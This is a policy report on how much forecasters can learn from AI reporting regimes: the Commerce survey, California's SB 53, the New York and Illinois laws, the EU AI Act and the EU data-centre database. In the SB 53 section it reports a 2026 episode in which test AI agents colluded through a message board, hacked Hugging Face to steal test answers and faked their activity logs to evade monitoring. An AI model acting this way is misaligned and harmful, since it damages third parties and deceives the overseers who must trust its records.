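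A forecaster trying now might do better to ask for the blank questionnaire and the number of companies that received it. No company supplied either, so the secrecy clause should not cover them. Neither contains trend data, but the questionnaire would show whether the bureau asked for training compute.

### Why the chip surveys produced public figures

Commerce has published results from other industries. In September 2021, during a worldwide shortage of computer chips, it asked chip makers and their customers about supply, demand and stocks. More than 150 companies answered, including nearly every major producer. In January 2022, the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported that the median buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The figure covered only the chips that buyers found hardest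 to get and, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, was the median of just 25 chip users.

This one request was enough to calculate a rate of change because it covered two different years. The bureau could likewise have estimated a trend from a single round of the AI survey by asking each developer for the compute used in its largest training run in each of the past five years.

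The 2021 request was voluntary, however, and the Commerce Secretary complained that in a few instances the department "didn't really get what we needed" (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). The request is therefore weak evidence of what Commerce can publish when it forces companies to answer under the Defense Production Act.

A later survey on older-generation chips is a much closer comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent out both this survey and the AI survey in the same month, under the same law. In its instructions to companies, *Mature Node Semiconductor Assessment*, the bureau described the ban on publication as applying to "identifiable information". The statute does not contain the word "identifiable", but the bureau evidently thinks it may publish combined results. It likewise promised to release data from a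 survey of the space industry only "in aggregated form".

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the results of the older-chip survey in December 2024, in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. The bureau had data from 97 companies that use chips in their products and 22 organisations that supply them. It estimated that Chinese-owned factories had made 2.8 per cent of the chips in the users' products, and found that 44 per cent of the users could not tell whether their products contained any of these chips. It also reported companies' plans, including that 77 per cent of the suppliers expected to use outside chip factories more by 2032. The report quoted comments from unnamed companies.

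So the secrecy clause alone does not explain why the AI survey produced nothing. Lack of time does not fully explain it either, since the older-chip report took about eleven months and the AI order lasted almost twelve months after its survey went out. Commerce may have had less reason to publish the AI results. It used the 2021 chip results to urge Congress to pass $52 billion in funding for the industry, but it described the AI reports as a tool for defence planning.

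The small number of AI developers was probably a serious obstacle in any case. Thousands of companies buy chips, but at most 15 exceeded the AI thresholds, including companies that only owned clusters. If five companies report, the median is the third largest figure, and people who follow the industry could probably name the company it belongs to. A reader would have little chance of guessing which company is behind the median of 25 figures, which is the thirteenth largest.

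Percentages have the same weakness. If the bureau announced that three of four developers planned a training run above 10²⁷ operations, the developer with no such plan would know that all its rivals had one.

Having many respondents does not remove the problem entirely. In the older-chip survey, three large companies accounted for more than half of the chip use that respondents identified, and for 80 per cent of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips. Statistical offices often withhold totals that a few companies dominate, but here the bureau published percentages without naming the three companies among the 97 respondents. If three companies dominated a total for AI training compute, most readers could name them.

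## California's incident reports and risk summaries

No law required the Commerce Department to publish anything from its AI survey, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires officials to report on some of what developers tell them. The law took effect in January 2026, and from 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on serious AI incidents. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Covered companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

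Forecasters might hope that the yearly reports will become an official series of figures on frontier AI. Whether they do depends on which events count as incidents, how many of them developers report, and how much the office decides to include.

### What developers must send

Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, requires incident reports to include at least the date, the reasons for reporting, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services could probably add questions, but the law does not require it to ask for the model's name, its training compute or the cost of the damage.

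Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be the police instead of the emergency office. They can amend a report if they learn more. Since the 15 days start at discovery, one year's reports may include events from earlier years.

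The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
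- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

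Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. Earlier versions of the bill were broader, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. This made the reports less useful for forecasting. Disasters are rare and near misses are usually more common, so a count of near misses would show a change in the trend sooner. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports partly for this reason.

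Large frontier developers can replace the usual three-month interval for their internal-use summaries with "another reasonable schedule" by writing to Cal OES, according to its reporting portal's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Two companies' summaries may therefore cover different periods.

These summaries would probably interest forecasters more than the incident reports, because they concern models that outsiders often cannot test. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would require developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, which no major developer did at the time. The September amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. Large developers must still publish summaries of risk assessments for the models they release. For internal use, they must publish a framework that describes how they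 assess the risk, but not what they conclude.

### Who may see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. Covered employees are staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and their reports warn the authorities about a danger or a breach of the law. Officials can share some of these documents more freely than others.

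| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Employee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient in the state | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
| Available through a records request | No | No | No |
| Sharing that the law expressly allows | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | None | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
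| Yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Required | Not required | Required |

The office must limit access to "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. This clearly covers the quarterly summaries. It might also cover an incident report if the developer says the incident involved internal use, but another part of the same section lets the office send incident reports to the legislature. The law does not specify which rule prevails.

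The office and the Attorney General can choose whether to share an incident report. Before sharing one, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. According to CalMatters, even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions.

Sharing incident reports with the federal government might help a forecaster a little. California's exemption does not apply to federal records, so once a federal agency holds a report, anyone can request it under FOIA. The agency would probably cite Exemption 4, or Exemption 1 if it had classified the report. In the Ninth Circuit, a requester could at least argue that an account of a model deceiving its developer is not commercial information, because it reveals little about sales or profits.

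A public records request to California could also ask for the number of reports received, the blank form or the letters in which developers set their own schedules. The exemption covers the reports themselves and doesn't mention any of these. The office might find other grounds for refusing, but a forecaster who learned how many summaries each company had sent would at least know whether the reporting system was working.

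The section does not make it a crime for the office to publish an incident report, whereas the Defense Production Act does so for answers to the Commerce survey. But the office states on its portal that developers can submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries "confidentially", a word the statute uses only for the summaries. A developer could cite the portal's wording as a promise of secrecy, like the one that protected some of Monsanto's data. If a court agreed, the office would have made later publication harder by offering more confidentiality than the law required.

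### The yearly report

Each anonymised yearly report goes to the legislature and the governor. It must cover the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report. The office must leave out trade secrets, security-sensitive details, and anything that another law forbids it to release.

The section does not require Cal OES to publish the report, but the public will probably see it. The office already lists past reports on subjects such as earthquake warnings and school cybersecurity on its web page, *Reports to the Legislature*.

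The report will cover incidents the office has reviewed, and their number may differ from the number that happened or the number that developers reported. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it hired more staff and reviewed more public reports, the total could rise even if AI systems behaved no differently. A backlog could also delay some incidents until the next year's total.

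The law does not require an aggregate report on the internal-use summaries. Where a rule covers all three kinds of confidential document, as the public-records exemption does, the law lists all three. For the office's yearly report it lists only critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General reports separately each year on what employees disclose. The omission of the summaries is unlikely to be an oversight, since the September amendments had just taken the underlying assessments out of public view.

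Still, the incident report could reveal something about internal use, because developers must say whether each incident involved it and the office could publish the share that did. The office might also be allowed to state how many summaries it received and from how many companies, since that would not give anyone access to the summaries. But it isn't required to do either, and it has little reason to volunteer the information when it must guard these documents closely.

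Anonymising the reports will be difficult with so few companies. As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to exceed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was publicly known to meet the revenue test too, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI. If the first report described a single incident, readers would have only a few companies to guess from. The office may respond by publishing only the number of incidents. It could also combine several years, but then readers couldn't calculate a yearly rate of change.

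### The first year

As of early December 2026, neither a count of the reports nor a records request for one seems to have become public. The most informative public evidence comes from a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. She also said none of the frontier companies had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed.

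The committee had met to discuss a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out that summer. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of them were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a message board. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

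Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That seems right for three of the four kinds of incident. The attack apparently injured nobody, and stolen test answers fall far short of a billion dollars of damage.

It is less clear whether the episode fits the deception category. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. This happened during a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skill. The state could argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable, and the yearly count will depend on judgements like this one.

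The public learned a good deal about the attack anyway. OpenAI disclosed it and gave the research organisations METR and Redwood Research some access to investigate. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed cases in which their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. California's reporting rules did not entitle the state to this information, and that gap, rather than secrecy, limited what the state knew. A forecaster who read the news could therefore have known as much as an official who relied on the reporting system.

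However, this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company limited the investigators to an 18-day period starting in late June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A legal duty to report would matter most for a company that didn't want to disclose anything.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law would then cover events like the Hugging Face attack, but later counts would be hard to compare with those for 2026 unless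 the office applied the new definition to older events.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI over the attack and blamed a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's 16 November report, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The case could make more detail public than an incident report would have, because the exemption for incident reports does not apply to court filings. But judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before much becomes public.

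*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of how California should apply SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on stronger rules. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check what the companies say. The report argues that early choices, including how officials triage information about incidents, will shape the state's approach for years. It also says California will need to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

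Those early choices matter for forecasting too. If the office sorts incidents into fixed categories from the first report, rather than inventing a new scheme each year, readers can later compare the same kinds of incidents across years, even if lawmakers add new categories. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may consider the study's advice.

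### What a yearly count could show

A forecaster would most like to know how often frontier AI systems cause serious trouble. The published count mixes that with several other things. Roughly,

expected count = n × λ × s × p

where n is the number of developers the law covers, λ is the number of serious events per developer each year, s is the share of those events that meet the legal definition, and p is the share of qualifying events that developers report. The forecaster wants λ but sees only the product.

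The count of reported incidents could rise from two in one year to nine in the next even if each developer had as many serious events as before. If the number of developers doubled, a wider definition caught 1.5 times as large a share of events, and developers reported 1.5 times as large a share of those, the expected count would be 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9.

The number of developers covered is likely to change quickly because the computing threshold is fixed while training runs grow. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 5× a year, a developer whose largest training run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ the next year. A forecaster could divide the incident count by the number of developers, but the yearly report does not have to give that number. Outsiders would have to estimate it from the same incomplete public evidence on training compute that they use now.

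The legal definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" could also change. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them. A new threshold would add smaller companies to the count or remove them.

Some companies' incidents could drop out of California's count. The Office of Emergency Services may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to California. If a large developer switched, the state's count could fall even while incidents became more common.

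Small numbers would be hard to interpret even if nothing in the system changed. If reported incidents occur independently at a steady average of three a year, the chance of a year with none is about 5 per cent (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A report of zero would therefore be weak evidence against any rate below about three reported incidents a year. If developers reported only three in ten incidents, the true rate could be as high as ten a year.

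A rise in the count is also hard to judge. If the office counted two incidents one year and five the next, the underlying rate might not have changed. With a constant rate, each of the seven incidents is equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance that five or more fall in the second is 29/128, or about 23 per cent. Incidents may also come in clusters, because companies train similar models and run similar tests. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases within days of OpenAI's. Clustering makes large swings more likely, so a single year's jump is even weaker evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

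Under-reporting is harder to correct for because nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Before the law, only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters.

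Europe's experience suggests that a legal duty does not fully solve this. The EU also requires some developers to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The piece suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain why. California's deception category is similarly unclear, and a company that is unsure whether an event shows "materially increased" risk may decide that it doesn't.

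Forecasters can roughly check the incident count against the Attorney General's yearly report on employee disclosures. SB 53 protects employees who reveal that their company failed to report an incident. If many employees came forward in a year when companies reported almost nothing, forecasters would have reason to suspect that the count was too low. This would be only a hint, since employees may also report other dangers and breaches of the law.

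For these reasons, forecasters should not fit a growth curve to the first few counts. But if the office reported even one anonymous case of a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, many forecasters would have to reconsider what current systems can do. If most incidents involved internal use, that would suggest that public models lag behind the ones causing the incidents.

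The first report could accurately list zero reportable incidents even though models from at least three companies broke into other organisations' systems during the year it covers. Officials have already said that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify.

### New York and Illinois

More states will soon collect similar reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all set rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks requiring transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for making companies publish their safety plans, but those plans give forecasters few numbers.

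New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Officials would hear sooner, but the first reports might be less complete. The shorter deadline should make little difference to the yearly total of reported incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the plan was to rewrite much of it the next year to match California's wording. Forecasters probably won't be able to read New York's reports either, since Narayan treats them as confidential.

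Illinois does more than California or New York to check what companies say, because its law requires developers to have an outside party evaluate their models. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York dropped one from its bill after fierce opposition. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. An evaluator in Illinois might notice an incident that a company had failed to report, which would make the state's information more complete. Public forecasts would improve only if the state published a count of incidents or the evaluator's findings.

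New York's RAISE Act is weaker in a different respect because it lacks the whistleblower protections that CSIS found in most of the other laws and proposals it compared. If New York published an incident count, forecasters would have less reason to trust that insiders had exposed any incidents developers failed to report.

Reports from several states could also create a new counting problem, because the big developers operate nationwide and might report the same incident in each state. If California published a count of four, and New York and Illinois each published three, the true total could be anywhere from four to ten. Company names and dates would show which reports describe the same incident, but an anonymised report would probably leave them out. The states may also define incidents differently, so an event could count in one state and not in another.

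Narayan proposes a way for states to share confidential reports with one another. Financial regulators already have a secure platform for exchanging information, and he argues that New York could use it for AI safety reports without passing a new law. The case for sharing is strong because some of the most serious risks may appear in models that companies use internally before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, and a state that learns of such a problem could warn the others.

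California might have trouble sharing its reports and summaries outside the state, though it could more easily receive New York's reports. SB 53 lets state officials send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own, and it names no outside recipients for the summaries of risks from internal use.

On its own, Narayan's plan would widen the information gap between officials and the public, because only officials would learn more. It could still help forecasters indirectly if officials who saw one another's reports removed duplicate reports of the same incident and published one national count. But a secure channel between regulators would not oblige them to publish it.

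## The European Union's model files and data-centre figures

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, requires developers to record figures that California does not ask for, including their training compute and energy use. A separate energy law requires data-centre operators to report how much power their equipment can draw. Forecasters see little of this data. Developers keep most of the AI Act figures in their files until an official asks for them. The data-centre figures go into a government database every year, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes only totals and averages.

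### What developers send, keep and publish

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that they will meet it, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the act. Officials could therefore hear about a large training run before it finishes. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model qualifies. As under Biden's order, a developer could in principle show this without giving an exact compute figure.

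Developers must include the exact figure in their technical documentation, which they must keep up to date and give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025, so files on older models, which a forecaster would need to measure growth, may not exist yet.

Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build products on a model. Signatories fill in a standard form, which should make their answers easier to compare, but they send it to the office only on request. Under the code's safety chapter, however, they send the office a report on the risks and safeguards of each systemic-risk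 model around the time they release it. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

| Item | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk condition | The Commission, automatically | No |
| Technical documentation, including training compute and energy use | The AI Office, on request | No |
| Safety reports under the code of practice | The AI Office, automatically | Summaries, in some cases |
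| Serious incident reports | The AI Office, automatically | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Not required |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes |
| List of models with systemic risk | Everyone, once the Commission publishes it | Required |

The legal scholars Margoni and King (2026) call this a "tiered transparency architecture". Forecasters are in the tier that gets the fewest numbers. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties for all developers, but only the summary of training content must be published. The summary describes the data a developer used and does not have to include training compute.

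Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in the material they receive, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The article makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalists and whistleblowers, among others. That exception might help someone who exposes wrongdoing but would rarely help a forecaster who wants a compute figure.

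Two less obvious rules in Article 78 could matter more for trend data. Officials may request only data they strictly need for their task, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The AI Office could probably publish a total for several developers if nobody could work out one company's figure from it. But compiling statistics may not count as a strict need. If the office checked a model's training compute in 2026 and deleted the number in 2028, it couldn't use that number to calculate a growth rate in 2030.

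### The missing list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information (European Commission, *Article 52*). As of early December 2026, no such list seems to be public. Trade secrets could justify leaving out an unannounced model, but they are a poor reason to withhold the whole list, since many of the models that belong on it are well-known products.

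A list would help forecasters only modestly. Most of the listed models would have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model just over that threshold would look the same as one trained with a hundred times as much compute. Some might be below the threshold, because the European Commission can designate a smaller model for reasons such as its number of users or the tools it can use, and has noted that a model's autonomy can be decisive. A model over the threshold might also be missing from the list, because its developer can argue that it does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission may agree.

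The dates when models joined the list would be more useful. If its largest run grew 5× a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, a developer now at a tenth of the threshold would pass it in about 17 months (log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years). The order in which companies appeared would show how far the followers trail the leaders, but little about the leaders themselves. Outside researchers already count models above such thresholds and could use an official list to check whether they had missed any.

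### New powers since August 2026

The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test models itself. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Detailed procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials who evaluate a model may ask for its weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they tested. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests,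 but the experts must keep what they learn confidential.

If the Commission ran the same tests on each new generation of models, these powers could produce very good trend data that did not depend on what companies chose to report. But the regulation does not require the Commission to repeat tests or publish results, and it bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, partly through outside lawyers and experts who must keep the unredacted documents to themselves, but forecasters have no right to see that evidence.

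The public may still learn something from enforcement. The Commission can ask companies to mark the business secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it expects to release versions without them. A decision to fine a developer for an incomplete file could confirm that officials had looked at the file, even if the published version left out the compute figure.

The EU has also been revising the AI Act through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's summary, the main change for these models is more central oversight by the AI Office. If one office supervises more of the market, it can compare companies more easily than 27 national authorities could. But this changes only which officials see the information, and forecasters still don't have access to it.

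### How a request for documents would go

The EU's nearest equivalent to FOIA is Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents that the Commission, Parliament or Council holds. A forecaster might use it to ask the Commission for a developer's notification of a new model, hoping that it contains the training compute.

The Commission can give the forecaster only documents it holds. It should have the notification, because developers send that automatically, but it would have the technical file only if the AI Office had requested it. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer, and it would consult the developer unless the answer was obvious.

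The developer would probably object, and the Commission would then apply Article 4(2) of the regulation. This requires it to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The harm has to be reasonably foreseeable. In 2020 the EU's highest court let the European Medicines Agency release a drug company's clinical study report, because the company had not explained specifically how release would harm it. An AI developer could probably give a better explanation, though this would be easier for a current model than for an old one, as it is under FOIA.

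If the Commission finds that release would do harm, it must weigh that harm against the public interest in release. This gives the forecaster an argument that an American requester lacks, because Exemption 4 has no balancing test. But EU courts usually require more than a general appeal to transparency, so "better forecasts help society prepare" would probably not be enough. The forecaster would do better to name a decision that depends on the figure, such as how much electricity a region should plan for, and explain why public estimates are inadequate.

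The Commission could also cite the regulation's protection for inspections and investigations, particularly if it had obtained a file while looking into a possible breach. It must still release any part of a document that no exception covers, so the forecaster might get the date of the notification and the model's name with the compute figure blacked out. After a refusal, the forecaster can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

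If a document concerns emissions into the environment, the public interest in disclosure overrides commercial interests, as Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains. A forecaster might therefore ask for the energy used in training, which would allow a rough estimate of training compute. But electricity use is not itself an emission, so even if a gas-fired power station supplies the data centre, the developer could argue that its file describes consumption rather than emissions.

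### The data-centre database

The same environmental arguments have become central to a dispute over the EU's data-centre figures. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres to disclose their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and requires reports from operators whose installed servers, storage and network equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts (kW). The first reports were due in September 2024, with later reports due every May from 2025.

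Each report covers one site over the previous calendar year. Operators give the site's name, owner and location, its installed computing power demand in kilowatts, its total energy consumption, how much of that energy went to computing equipment, and its water use. They also report their use of renewable energy, the heat they recover and the refrigerants in their cooling systems. None of the indicators separates AI from other uses.

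Operators must report the combined performance of their servers, using a standard efficiency test. The permitted methods include looking up ratings by CPU, the general-purpose processor in a server, so the result may reflect little of the performance of the specialised chips used for most AI training. The Commission does not have to publish this indicator, even as a total.

For each country and for the EU as a whole, it must publish:

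- the number of reporting sites and how many fall into each size category
- total installed computing power, energy consumption and water consumption
- average efficiency ratios, including power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

It can break the averages down by size or type of site only where at least three sites contribute.

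The first results came out in a July 2025 report, and the Commission also has a public dashboard, according to the European Commission's *Energy-efficient, sustainable data centres*. The totals are badly incomplete. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, gives the response rate as only 36 per cent of eligible data centres, or about 770 sites, which implies about 2,100 eligible sites. The Journal, an Irish news site, gives the rate as 38 per cent. The Commission considers only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

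The Journal found that 18 Irish sites had reported but that no national total for Ireland was available. Data centres use about half of the electricity in the Dublin area, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, so Ireland's total would be more useful than most countries' totals to a forecaster studying where Europe's computing capacity is concentrated.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a draft of new rules from March 2026, has an "[x]" in place of the figure for EU data centres' electricity consumption in 2023. The first round of reports covered that year, and complete reports would have supplied most of the data needed, so the Commission seems to have had trouble with its own numbers. However, drafts often have gaps, and someone may simply not have filled this one in.

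### How individual sites became secret

Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. This covers everything an operator reports, including a building's floor area. The article also classifies the information as commercially sensitive for the purposes of Regulation 1049/2001, which gives officials a reason to refuse requests for it.

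The draft that the Commission circulated in December 2023 did not contain this clause and provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical articles making data on individual sites confidential. The Commission put this wording into the final text almost unchanged, as Schmidt and Joyner reported in April 2026. In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the data confidential.

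Microsoft's submission, quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, gave two main reasons. Figures on electricity use and data traffic would show competitors where demand was growing and where to invest, and they could help attackers, for example by revealing how much traffic would overwhelm a site. The security argument is stronger for network capacity than for annual electricity use. The commercial argument resembles the one about grocery chains in the food-stamp case.

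The process was less one-sided than the Commission's critics can make it look. The barristers at Landmark Chambers point out that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and other documents, and that it rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the matter added that officials feared operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's data. That fear would be reasonable if the scheme were voluntary, but reporting is compulsory. Even with confidentiality, nearly two thirds of eligible sites have not reported so far.

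### Whether the clause is lawful

AlgorithmWatch argues that the clause contradicts the law it is supposed to implement. The 2023 directive requires governments to make operators publish their data, except information the law protects as a trade secret or as confidential. The 2024 regulation instead treats every figure for an individual site as confidential. The Commission based its reading on another part of the directive, under which the European database should be public "on an aggregated level". That wording supports publishing only totals in the database, but it doesn't obviously support refusing every request for the data behind them.

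The other objection comes from the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information that the EU has joined. Under the treaty, public authorities may withhold commercial information, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. In case C-266/09, the EU's highest court held that officials must do this weighing for each request. Lawmakers can set criteria to guide them but cannot do the weighing in advance for a whole class of documents.

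The committee that oversees the treaty reached a similar conclusion about Slovakia, whose nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information confidential. Landmark Chambers thinks the data-centre clause is inconsistent with both decisions, and ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could break EU transparency rules. The case against the clause looks strong, because a rule that lets nobody consider whether a five-year-old electricity figure still matters to competitors is hard to reconcile with case-by-case weighing.

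In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and urged the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). Reporters working with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested the data in all 27 member states and asked the Commission for a sample. They describe meeting "a wall of silence" (Lighthouse Reports, *Data Centre Silence*, 2026). In September the newsroom took the dispute to the treaty's compliance committee (Lighthouse Reports, *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026).

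Forecasters cannot count on quick results. The committee can find a breach and recommend changes, but it cannot annul an EU regulation. It has found the EU in breach of other parts of the treaty five times, according to Transparency International EU, and two of those cases are still open. A ruling from an EU court would have more force, but someone would first have to request the data, be refused and sue.

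The Commission has chosen limited openness. On 21 September 2026 it published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which Parliament and the Council of member governments then had two months to examine. Each reporting site will get a public label with grades from A to G for its energy and water use. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters. The March draft kept everything not on the label confidential.

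The grades will help people compare how efficiently two sites run but not how large they are, because PUE is a ratio, and a 2-megawatt (MW) site can have the same PUE as a 500 MW one. The labels could still help forecasters if together they form a public list of reporting sites, which researchers could compare with planning documents and satellite images.

### From megawatts to AI chips

A forecaster would like to convert the published totals into a number of AI chips. The sum itself is simple:

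N = a × P ÷ w

where N is the number of H100-equivalents, P is the installed computing power, a is the share of that power that goes to AI chips, and w is the power each H100-equivalent needs. The database gives P for the sites that reported. Suppose the total for a country is 1,000 MW, and an H100 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server around it. If AI chips account for 10 per cent of the power, the country has about 77,000 H100-equivalents. If they account for 40 per cent, it has about 308,000. Nothing the Commission publishes would tell the forecaster which is closer.

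Even if the sites that reported used all their power for AI, they could hold no more than about 770,000 H100-equivalents. Most eligible sites have not reported, so the country as a whole could have more.

Growth in the published total is also an unreliable guide to growth in AI capacity. If the response rate rose from 36 to 54 per cent and the newly reporting sites resembled the old ones, the total would rise by half even if no one had installed any chips. A real increase could come from ordinary cloud services. AI capacity can also grow much faster than power does, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

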